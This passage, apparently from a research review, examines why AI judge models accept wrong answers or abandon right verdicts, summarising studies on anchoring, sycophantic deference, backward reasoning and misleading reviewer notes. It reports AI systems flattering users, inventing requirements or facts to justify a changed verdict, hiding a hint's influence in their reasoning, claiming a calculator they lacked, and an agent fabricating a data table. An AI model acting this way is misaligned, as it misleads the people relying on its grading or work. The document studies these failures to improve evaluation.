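When a judge writes its own reference answer, its grading can be no better than that answer. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 reference answers for MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. In their own experiment, giving a judge its own wrong answer as a reference sometimes made its grading worse. On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its agreement with experts when choosing between two responses fell from 0.30 with no reference to 0.16 with its own.

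To test whether the reference's author matters, the researchers compared several kinds of reference across all five judges, using only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement was 0.69 with an expert's answer and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had confirmed as correct, a difference within the margins of error. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with an expert's answer that the researchers had altered to be wrong. Checking a model's answer may therefore be nearly as useful as paying an expert to write one, but using an unchecked answer is risky. A few judges detected the error in the wrong reference and overruled it.

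Newer models defer to references as well. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. All five were more accurate when given the official solution. Claude's average marking error fell from 12.0 to 6.5 per cent of the available marks, and GPT-5.2's from 13.1 to 8.3 per cent. A false solution pushed every model's error well above the human baseline, although the models still ranked the answers in roughly the right order. A reference is therefore another possible source of anchoring, and a wrong one can be worse than having none.

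A judge that has the correct answer can still give a wrong verdict. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave verifiers the correct answers to nearly 4,000 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and asked them only to decide whether a model's response agreed. In the simplest version of the task, where verifiers saw just the final answer, xVerify-9B-C, a model trained for this kind of comparison, was right 89 per cent of the time. The task is harder than matching text because "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" are the same answer, while expressions that differ by one sign are not. In other experiments, judges may have accepted some wrong answers because they had the right answer but compared it with the response incorrectly.

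### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

Facts are often easier to recognise than to recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games played around 2013, and it got half of them right. When they proposed a score and asked whether it was correct, the model accepted 80 per cent of the true scores and rejected 88 per cent of the false ones. A blind check that accepted only scores matching the model's own answer would pass almost no false scores, but would also reject about half of the true ones. The model could often reject a wrong score without being able to supply the right one, so asking it to recall the score underestimates how well it can check a proposed score.

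The same researchers found that recognition also has a weakness. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as that something called Hoibalbali cures a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm these facts before they could state them. The researchers then rewrote the training sentences to give a different answer and continued training. The models now gave the new answer to open questions, but they still said yes when asked whether the old one was correct.

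This likely happened because the new training text didn't indicate that the old answer had become wrong. This error differs from anchoring, but a blind comparison would catch both. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 made a milder version of the error with real pop charts. When asked whether a song held a certain position in a given week, they were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that position a week earlier or later.

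Checking can also reveal problems in the question itself. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave six models tax cases, some of which contained contradictory facts, so that the right response was to decline to answer. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet solved the cases without working through them step by step, they declined only 7.4 and 43.2 per cent of the contradictory ones. When a separate request asked only whether the facts were consistent, they spotted the contradiction in 70.7 and 78.4 per cent. Neither request included a candidate answer, so exposure to one can't explain the difference. This is a reason not to assume that the solution a judge produces on its own is the best it can do.

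### Has the gap shrunk in newer models?

Newer judges make fewer mistakes on problems like the ones GPT-4 misjudged in 2023, at least partly because they can solve more of them. It is less clear whether they have become better at rejecting wrong answers to problems they can solve. Several experiments found that models from 2025 and 2026 still accept some of these answers, but the experiments use different tasks and measures, so their results can't be combined into a single estimate of how much judges have improved in this respect.

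*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested four open models and two leading commercial ones on proofs that people had already graded. The smaller open models were at most about 10 per cent less accurate than the commercial ones, but up to 25 per cent less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. Prompt wording affected every model's accuracy. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it already had the mathematical ability, but ordinary judging prompts had not brought it out. Zhou's experiment showed the same general problem, though exposure may not be the cause here. A judge of proofs has to read the proof and cannot just compare final answers.

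Judges that read images as well as text have a similar problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten of them on answers with persuasive explanations. Telling them to answer the question themselves before judging increased their rejection of wrong answers by 13 per cent, while telling them to be conservative increased it by 25 per cent. Answering first was much less effective than in Zhou's experiment, where it almost eliminated false acceptances. A judge that misreads an image will probably also get the answer wrong on its own, which may explain part of the difference.

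Longer reasoning does not reliably solve this problem. Lu and colleagues found that training models to reason made them better at improving other model families' answers by checking them, but worse at improving their own. Davidson and colleagues varied how much GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 reasoned before answering, and found almost no change in how many facts they could recall or in their overall accuracy as verifiers. With more reasoning, however, the OpenAI models became more likely to accept both true and false statements, while Gemini 3 became less biased towards acceptance. The smallest OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Nano, refused to answer most direct questions about poorly documented facts, but still gave verdicts when asked to check answers to those questions.

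## Why does seeing the answer change the verdict?

A judge that can solve a problem might still accept a wrong answer to it for several reasons. It may repeat text already in its prompt or drift towards a number it has seen. It may check whether the answer is consistent rather than whether it is true, reason backwards from the proposed result, or defer to the person who suggested it. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors and would need a different remedy. Most of the evidence comes from models answering questions with a suggestion in the prompt, not judging answers, so it applies to judges only indirectly.

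In some of these experiments, researchers examined what happens inside the models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. It then gives every possible next token a probability. Within the layers, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In activation patching, researchers record a model's internal state, or activations, in one run and insert it into another. If the second run's output changes to match the first's, the inserted state helped to cause that output.

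### Repeating text that is already in the prompt

Any token in a prompt, even a random one, becomes more likely to appear in the output. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) named this effect contextual entrainment. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that it also applies to whole sentences, including false ones, in 26 models. One of their prompts stated that Tokyo is part of France, then asked which country Tokyo is in. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 79 per cent of such questions correctly without a statement and 22 per cent after a false one. The version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to a judge model, fell from 79 to 55 per cent.

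Liu and Chu also found part of the cause. In six models, putting a sentence in the prompt made each of its tokens about 7.5 times as likely on average. Switching off 2 to 4 per cent of the attention heads reduced this to about three times, while switching off the same number of random heads changed almost nothing. Accuracy recovered much less. When the prompt included a true but irrelevant statement, switching off the heads raised accuracy from 61 to 65 per cent on average.

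If repetition affects judges, a judge that solves a problem with the candidate answer in view should sometimes copy that answer's mistakes. GPT-4 did this in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, but Zhou's judge rarely did, even with a wrong candidate answer in the prompt. Repetition also can't easily explain why a judge that gives only a verdict outputs "correct", since that word need not appear in the candidate answer.

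### Being pulled towards a number

Anchoring differs from repetition in that the output moves towards a number in the prompt without necessarily reproducing it. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested for anchoring with 100 questions. For 60 of them, they first asked whether the true value was higher or lower than a given number (for example, whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords) and then asked for an estimate. For the other 40, they put an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result, before the question.

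They ran each version 100 times. A question of the first kind counted as anchored if the high and low numbers produced significantly different answers and the typical answer moved by more than 40 per cent of the gap between the two numbers. People's answers usually move by 40 to 60 per cent of the gap. A question with an irrelevant number counted as anchored if the answer changed by more than 20 per cent on average. By these measures, between 22 and 61 per cent of questions were anchored, depending on the model.

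To find where this happens, the researchers patched activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten anchored questions. The activations for the anchor's tokens influenced the answer only in layers before the middle of the network. The number therefore seems to affect how the model represents the question, before later layers produce an answer. This evidence is tentative because it comes from one model and very few questions, and the anchor's tokens influenced the answer no more than the words naming the question's subject did.

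A warning might not easily remove such an early effect, and the warnings Huang and colleagues tried did not help. Telling two models to think carefully slightly increased the share of anchored questions, from 35 to 37 per cent for Llama and from 40 to 43 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Giving them another turn to improve their answers also made things worse. Asking them to set a standard before answering reduced Llama's share to 25 per cent but left Qwen's almost unchanged.

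It is less certain whether longer reasoning helps. The reasoning models in Huang and colleagues' tests had the lowest rates, at 22 and 25 per cent, but they differed from the other models in other ways too. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared different amounts of deliberation and found that more deliberation did not reduce anchoring. Asking models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring slightly on all five test questions, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

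A model's certainty before it sees the anchor is a better predictor of how far its answer will move. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) gave six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 50 questions, each with nine possible answers. One question asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, sometimes after an anchor, a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79. Owusu and Feldman defined certainty as the probability of a model's most likely answer without an anchor, then measured how much probability moved between answers when they added the anchor.

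Models' answers moved less toward the anchor on questions where the models had been more certain. Accuracy made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for certainty, so confidently wrong answers moved about as little as confidently right ones. These are correlations, and the anchors were irrelevant numbers, whereas a candidate answer is a serious attempt at the question. If the pattern holds for judges, seeing a candidate answer should do the most harm on questions where a judge's unaided answers vary from one attempt to the next. A team can measure that variation without knowing the right answers.

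A judge that can solve a problem may still lack this kind of certainty. Owusu and Feldman measured certainty before the model wrote any working, and a judge that needs six lines of arithmetic to reach £80 may have no strong preference for £80 before it starts.

### Checking that the answer is consistent

A judge may perform a real check that tests the wrong thing. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) showed this with sums such as 5 + 8 in four models of up to 3.8 billion parameters. All four could complete every sum correctly. They could also sometimes spot the error when a solution gave 16 in either the sum or the final answer, but they struggled when it gave 16 in both. Qwen-2.5-1.5B told wrong solutions from correct ones in about 60 per cent of pairs when the error appeared once, and in only 12 per cent when it appeared twice.

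The researchers traced this to "consistency heads", attention heads that compare the two numbers and respond when the digits match, whether or not the sum is right. They took the activations of six such heads from a solution with mismatched numbers and inserted them while the model read the consistent error. The model then became much better at rejecting the error. Doing the same with six other heads did not have this effect.

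The models check for consistency in their middle layers, but the correct sum becomes readable only in higher layers, too late to be used in the check. Feeding the higher-layer state back into an early layer made the models far better at detecting consistent errors.

This resembles the judge in the ticket example, which confirmed every line of the £84 solution without checking whether the method was right. It also suggests why writing an answer down can help so much. Once the judge has written £80, that figure is part of the text, and every layer can use it in reaching the verdict. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested only one-digit addition in small models, so extending this explanation to larger judges is plausible, but they did not test it.

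### Reasoning backwards from the proposed answer

A judge that does write out its working may choose the steps to fit the candidate answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

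The written steps look like an ordinary calculation, and 0.8 is correct to one decimal place, since the true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. The researchers had to look inside the model to find out where it got 0.8.

A single artificial neuron usually serves many purposes, which makes a model's activity hard to read. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximates the original using about 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a number or an operation. For a given prompt, they graphed how the features influenced one another and the output. In this graph, the 4 from the user's suggestion and the upcoming multiplication by 5 combined to produce 0.8, which means the model had divided the suggested answer by 5.

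A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the output moved away from 0.8. When they changed the number the user suggested, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. In a similar problem using the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, the graph showed a real calculation and the final answer stayed correct whatever the user suggested.

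This is strong evidence that the model reasoned backwards in this case, but it doesn't show how often models do so. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the example as somewhat artificial. They also had a clear idea of what they would find. Their graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't show why the model used the suggestion.

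The contrast between the two problems suggests that backward reasoning is most likely where a judge can't do a step itself. Hiding the candidate answer would then keep the judge from working backward from it, but the judge still couldn't do the step. When Claude faced the cosine problem with no suggested answer, it appeared to guess, and claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. A judge in that position needs a real calculator as well as a prompt that hides the answer.

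Other studies suggest that reasoning after the decision also occurs in other tasks. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. The models sometimes switched to that option and justified it without mentioning the hint. The researchers could detect this from the models' internal activations before the reasoning began, even when the written text gave little sign of it.

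Written reasoning can leave out the hint without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a short text can't report everything that influenced an answer, so an omission may only mean that the reasoning is incomplete. For some of the models they tested, more than half of the explanations flagged for omitting a hint were faithful by other measures.

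### Why a fluent justification is weak evidence of a check

A justification is evidence that the judge checked an answer only if the judge would have been less likely to write it without checking. Suppose a judge writes a convincing justification 95 per cent of the time when it has checked and 90 per cent of the time when it has not. A convincing justification is then almost no evidence that the judge checked, because it multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

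In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) explain how such a text can arise. They measured how strongly each of three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, favoured one option before it wrote any reasoning. They then compared this preference with the reasoning that followed, mainly in Mistral-7B on common-sense questions.

When the model strongly favoured one option at the start, its reasoning was shorter and more often stated an explicit conclusion. A larger share of the reasoning explained the favoured option, and less of it explained why the others were wrong. The model usually ended up choosing the option it had first favoured, whether or not that option was right. Its reasoning could therefore look most decisive when it had done the least to test the answer.

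A model's initial preference also affected how it used an explanation written by another model. On common-sense questions where the explanation supported a different option from the one Mistral-7B favoured, Mistral-7B adopted the explanation's answer 83 per cent of the time when its own preference was weak, but only 51 per cent when it was strong.

The study is correlational, and the preference was the model's own, not one suggested by a candidate answer. Its findings apply to judges only if reading a plausible answer creates a similar preference, as the hint experiments suggest. Tools may not remove the problem, since *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests that a tool-using judge with a prior view may stop searching once it finds weak supporting evidence.

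A reader who wants to know whether a judge checked an answer should look for something the candidate didn't supply. In the ticket example, a line stating that the fare was £100 before the cut would be good evidence, because that figure appears nowhere in the £84 solution. Praise for the clear, step-by-step arithmetic would not be good evidence, because it draws only on the solution itself.

### Deferring to the person who gave the answer

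Someone's endorsement of a candidate answer can affect the verdict separately from the answer's content. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7 per cent of the time, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

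The researchers then checked which option Llama-3.1-8B would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In the early layers, it showed no clear preference with or without the opinion. Without the opinion, it later came to prefer the correct answer. When the opinion was included, the model began shifting towards the user's answer at about layer 16, and that answer was dominant by layer 19. The opinion appears to have prevented a preference for the correct answer from forming, rather than reversed an existing one.

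Wang and colleagues also used activation patching. Inserting the state from a run without an opinion reduced agreement with the user, and the reverse swap increased it. But in Llama they made the swap at layer 32, the last layer, where the state is already close to the output. This shows that the model's final state carries the effect of the opinion, but it doesn't establish that the shift around layer 19 caused that effect.

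Claimed expertise usually made little difference. In six of the seven models, agreement rates for self-described beginners and self-described experts differed by at most 4 percentage points. The exception, Pythia, agreed with the experts about 7 points more often. Grammatical person usually mattered much more. Attributing the opinion to "they" instead of "I" reduced agreement by 5 to 26 points, depending on the model and the claimed expertise. Both versions named the same wrong option, so repetition alone can't explain the difference.

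A common explanation is that models learn to defer through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the language model to score well on those predictions. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis of RLHF preference data by Sharma and colleagues. People were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs, and training towards the predicted preferences sometimes made models less truthful. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) describes an account by Shapira and colleagues in which the second model learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality, and training then makes the language model agree with users more.

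This training probably strengthens deference, but it can't be the only source. Three of Wang and colleagues' models, Pythia, OPT and Falcon, had no training on human approval, yet they chose the user's wrong answer between 51 and 91 per cent of the time when the user described their expertise. They also agreed less when the wrong answer was presented as what "they" believe rather than what "I" believe, so that difference doesn't depend on approval training either. Some of the models' agreement may reflect uncertainty, because they do poorly on such questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and often unable to separate the effect of the learned preferences from that of the training algorithm.

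Deference may also work differently from one model to another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement on factual questions with agreement on opinions, and found that their internal representations were more unified in Gemma-3-12B than in Llama-3.1-8B. A correction for deference that works on opinions in one model may therefore fail on facts in another.

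### Which causes are established, and what each would call for

The evidence is causal where researchers changed something inside a model and its output changed in response. Comparing prompts with and without a suggestion also shows that the suggestion has an effect, but not how it works.

| Explanation | Evidence about the mechanism | Remedy it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Causal: switching off a few attention heads halves it | Keep the candidate answer out of the prompt while the judge solves the problem |
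| Anchoring | Causal tracing in one model on ten questions; the link with certainty is a correlation | Gather evidence blind, above all where the judge's unaided answers vary |
| Consistency checking | Causal, but only for simple sums in small models | Make the judge write its own result before its verdict |
| Backward reasoning | Causal in one traced case; its frequency in judges is unknown | Provide tools for steps the judge can't do, and fix their results before comparing |
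| Confirmation bias in written reasoning | Correlation only | Require evidence that the candidate answer did not supply |
| Deference | Behavioural evidence is strong, but patching the last layer says little about the mechanism; its origin in training is mostly observational | Remove opinions and names from the prompt, and change what training rewards |

None of these internal studies examined a judge deciding on a realistic candidate answer, but experiments on judges can help narrow down the causes. Zhou's judge almost stopped accepting wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer first, even though it could still see the candidate. If repetition or anchoring had been the main cause, the wrong candidate should also have distorted the answer the judge wrote down, and it rarely did. Deference is also unlikely, unless committing to an answer removes it. The result fits best with a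 judge that by default checks whether a solution is internally consistent, without comparing it with an answer of its own.

GPT-4's failures in 2023 seem to have had a different mixture of causes, since its own solutions often contained the same mistakes as the candidates. A team could separate the causes in a particular judge by showing it the same wrong answer as a bare result, with full working, as the user's belief and as a stranger's belief. If the judge accepted the answer more often as the user's belief than as a stranger's, that would indicate deference. If it accepted the answer more often with full working than as a bare result, it would probably be responding to the coherence of the solution, and removing the user's name would help little.

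## Does an earlier verdict bias a judge, even one that can inspect the work itself?

A judge model often receives someone else's verdict along with the answer. Suppose an agent drafts a reply to a customer, a judge scores it 2.5 out of 5, and the agent tries again. The judge may then receive the second draft with a line recording the attempt number and the earlier score. In other systems, a cheap classifier labels every item before a stronger model reviews it, or the judge's prompt includes a human reviewer's comment. When several judges debate an answer, they see one another's verdicts by design. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that debate sharply increased judges' biases after the first exchange, and that the increase lasted through later rounds.

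An earlier verdict may well be right, so a judge that takes it into account isn't necessarily making a mistake. But if the judge partly copies that verdict, it no longer provides a fully independent second opinion.

### Scores that carry no information

Kapetanovic and colleagues showed their judges random earlier scores, all below the pass mark of 4, so the judges had no reason to change their minds. The 20 texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, which GPT-5.2 had written to be competent but unexceptional. The judges scored each text using three prompts: one with no added information, one with a line saying the text was a revision, and one with a line that also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The experiment made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, prompt and temperature setting, or 192,000 in total, of which 185,271 produced a usable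 score.

The table compares the prompt containing an earlier score with the prompt containing no added information.

| Judge | Change in average score (0–5 scale) | Change in share of texts accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
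| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The change in score was distinguishable from zero for every model except the last, but neither of the two increases in acceptance was statistically clear. Claude's change in score varied a lot between texts, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.14 to −0.25. Scores for code reviews hardly changed, while scores for the other three kinds of text fell by about 0.3 points on average. Thousands of repeated calls make the averages for these 20 texts precise, but they can't show how well the results apply to other texts.

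The experiment used only low earlier scores, because a draft that passes doesn't normally come back for another judgment. It therefore shows judges becoming too harsh. A high earlier score might make them too lenient, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test that.

The researchers also tested whether the size of the earlier score mattered. GPT-4.1 outputs a probability for each possible token, so they could see how close it came to giving a different score. On one creative-writing task, the probability that its score began with a 5 fell from 93 per cent with no added information to almost zero with an earlier score, and nearly all of that probability moved to 4. An earlier score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9.

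An anchored estimate usually rises and falls with the earlier score, but on this task GPT-4.1 seems to have responded to being told that the text had failed before, and paid little attention to how badly. On a summary task, however, each additional point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the first pattern, and two larger Llama models showed no clear shift.

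### Wrong labels on real messages

The same researchers then tested whether GPT-4.1 would correct the mistakes of an older classifier based on Llama 3 8B. They used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited, and the classifier had got about half of them wrong.

On the 222 messages that the classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6 per cent of the time when it didn't see the classifier's label and 11.3 per cent when it did. It gave the same wrong label as the classifier 66 per cent of the time without seeing the label and 82 per cent after seeing it. Hiding the label would therefore have prevented some errors but left most of them in place.

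For the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. Its accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent. Of the 167 it had labelled correctly without help, it switched to the wrong label on 17 (10 per cent).

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One told the judge to reason through each criterion before scoring, and the other warned it to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers. On a single summary task, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. With the warning, the score no longer rose or fell with the earlier number, but it was still lower overall.

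The warning worked better on the messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4 per cent with or without the wrong label, although it still switched to the supplied label on 7 of the 163 messages it had labelled correctly. With step-by-step reasoning, it switched on 20 of 149.

When GPT-4.1 could see the old label, the warning and the step-by-step reasoning each raised its correction rate on the classifier's mistakes to 22.5 per cent. Given the same prompts without the label, it corrected 29.7 per cent with the warning and 36.9 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. Asking for more reasoning made GPT-4.1 better at correcting mistakes, but showing it the old label took away much of the improvement.

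### Giving the judge its own evidence

These judges had only a text and a prompt. A judge with tools can check whether the earlier verdict was right. *Grounded but Not Immune* tested whether this ability keeps that verdict from biasing it.

Four judges each reviewed about 980 agent runs from five datasets, which covered database changes, file organisation, web research, terminal tasks and software repairs. The datasets' own checks established whether each run had succeeded. Each judge assessed each run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The verdict attributed to the expert was therefore correct only when the judge's had been wrong.

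| Judge | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 71% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75% | 75% |

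About half of these runs were software repairs. With the five datasets weighted equally, Opus abandoned 40 per cent of right verdicts, Qwen 38, GPT-OSS 27 and Sonnet 17. The worst single result was Qwen's on database tasks, where it abandoned 36 of 47 right verdicts. Sonnet abandoned only 3 per cent on software repairs, but it had also produced those repairs, so the low rate may reflect a bias towards its own work.

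Opus was the most accurate judge without the note, but also the most likely to abandon a right answer when the note contradicted it. If the note had appeared only where it was false, Opus's accuracy would have fallen to 47 per cent. All four judges were more likely to abandon a wrong verdict than a right one, so they were not following the note blindly. For Sonnet, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

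### How a judge abandons a right verdict

The researchers sorted the overturned verdicts into three types by comparing each run with what the same judge had done without the note.

In **over-trust**, the judge investigates about as well as before and reaches the right conclusion, but then gives the opposite verdict to match the note. One agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and concluded that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then wrote that it would "defer to the expert's judgment" and marked the run as a failure.

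Over-trust can also look like an ordinary difference of interpretation. In a web research task, an agent named a Wikipedia page in a footnote but didn't paste the link. Without the note, the judge accepted the footnote. With the note, it found the same footnote but counted the missing link as a reason to fail the answer. All three repeats had the same result.

In **fabrication**, which the researchers call hallucination, the judge invents a fact or requirement to justify the change. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had correctly sorted nine files by size. It then speculated that the official check would look in a different directory, although its own command had shown that it was already in the right one.

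In **under-investigation**, the judge stops at the first evidence that agrees with the earlier verdict. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 employees and analysed that. When the judge saw no earlier verdict, it counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25 per cent complete. After reading a note that an expert had found the work complete, it looked only at the made-up table and rated the work 95 per cent complete.

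A panel of three models classed 75 per cent of Opus's overturned verdicts and 67 per cent of Sonnet's as over-trust, and about 11 per cent of the two Claude judges' cases as under-investigation. The failures of Qwen and GPT-OSS were spread more evenly across the types. Three people labelled 97 cases from all the judges without seeing the panel's labels. By majority, they classed 73 per cent as over-trust, 18 per cent as under-investigation and 9 per cent as fabrication. The panel had labelled 26 of those cases as fabrication, compared with 9 for the people, so the panel's figures probably overstate how often judges make things up.

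### Why more investigation did not protect the Claude judges

Longer investigations went with fewer overturned verdicts for Qwen and GPT-OSS, but with more for the two Claude judges (correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet). The Claude results are the opposite of what we would expect if judges went wrong because they hadn't looked hard enough.

Over-trust helps explain this. A judge that has already counted the 200 records has the evidence it needs, and counting them again can't settle whether it should believe the count or the expert. Further searching may even turn up more small flaws that it can cite as reasons to fail the run.

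The correlations don't show that investigating caused the errors, because the researchers did not control how long the judges worked. Difficult runs probably need more checks and also leave more room for doubt. A conflict with the expert's claim may also lengthen an investigation. In the customer records case, the judge finished its checks, announced that it would reconcile them with the expert's claim, and ran three more queries before deferring. The Claude results are therefore a reason to doubt that telling a judge to look harder would fix over-trust, but they don't justify making it look less.

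### What makes a note persuasive

In a separate test, the researchers varied the wording of the note for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge read a failed run and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error it contained, first without a note and then with one claiming that every kind was present. The researchers measured how many of the initially unmarked kinds the judge added after seeing the note.

Sonnet added 80 per cent of these errors when the note named a domain expert as its source, 54 per cent when the source was an automated checker, and 38 per cent when it was an earlier model judge. It added 62 per cent with a note that the run was "definitely" showing the errors, and 22 per cent with "possibly".

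Asking Sonnet to check for the errors, without claiming that they were there, added only 22 to 24 per cent. This test had no correct answers to compare with, so some of the added errors may have been real. The figures therefore measure how easily the wording swayed the judge, not how often the judge was wrong. They suggest that a reviewer who suspects a fault can reduce this influence simply by saying where to look and leaving out the conclusion.

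False notes claiming failure usually misled judges more than false notes claiming success. On web research tasks, they overturned 53 per cent of correct verdicts, compared with 14 per cent for false notes claiming success. Software repairs were the exception, where false notes claiming failure overturned 21 per cent and those claiming success overturned 36 per cent. A judge that tends to approve flawed work when it has no note can therefore also reject good work when a note suggests a fault.

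### Four remedies

The researchers tried four remedies, all on Sonnet:

- A guard instruction warned that any earlier review might be unreliable and told the judge to reach its own conclusion.
- An evidence checklist made the judge list the task's requirements and cite something it had observed for each. This resembles the method of Andrade and colleagues, except that their judges set the standard before reading the run.
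- A learned skill gave the judge a page of advice drawn from its past mistakes.
- A sufficiency check reviewed each failing verdict and reversed it if it cited no specific failure.

The last column of the table is an added calculation. It assumes 1,000 verdicts, of which 750 were right before the judge saw a note contradicting each one.

| Remedy | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Net change in right verdicts, per 1,000 |
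|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −60 |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | about −8 |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | about −73 |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | about −28 |
| Sufficiency check | 16% | 29% | about −48 |

The starting rates are less favourable than Sonnet's totals in the earlier table, so it is safer to compare these remedies only with one another. The one-line warning did best. It prevented most of the harmful changes but also most of the helpful ones, because it made the judge discount the note whether or not the note was right. *Grounded but Not Immune* treats this lost benefit as a serious drawback. In this calculation the warning was still well worth using, since there were three times as many right verdicts to protect as wrong ones to correct.

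The evidence checklist was worse than doing nothing because it stopped few harmful changes but over a third of the helpful ones. A judge can cite evidence for every requirement and still interpret it to fit the note, as it did with the Wikipedia footnote.

The result may overstate how well the guard instruction works, because the researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see. Kapetanovic and colleagues also tailored their warning to the bias they wanted to prevent, and it worked on one task but failed on another.

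### What an artificial note can show about ordinary use

The note was artificial in that it claimed an expert's authority, expressed complete confidence, gave no reasons and always contradicted the judge. This makes it a good test of whether a note can change a verdict, since the run and the tools stayed the same. It can't be used to estimate how often notes mislead judges in practice, where most reviewers are sincere and many are right.

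In a much weaker note, someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" said the agent might not have finished. This note still overturned 11 per cent of correct verdicts on average across the judges and datasets, compared with 31 per cent for the expert's note. Comments like this could easily end up in a real judge's prompt.

The experiment also left out a case that may be common in practice, where the earlier verdict is wrong and the judge would have made the same mistake on its own. A note that agrees with the judge can't overturn its verdict, but it can make the judge less likely to notice the error on a closer look. The compliance messages are closer to this case because their wrong labels were real mistakes by another model, and GPT-4.1 often made the same ones.

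### Should the judge see the note at all?

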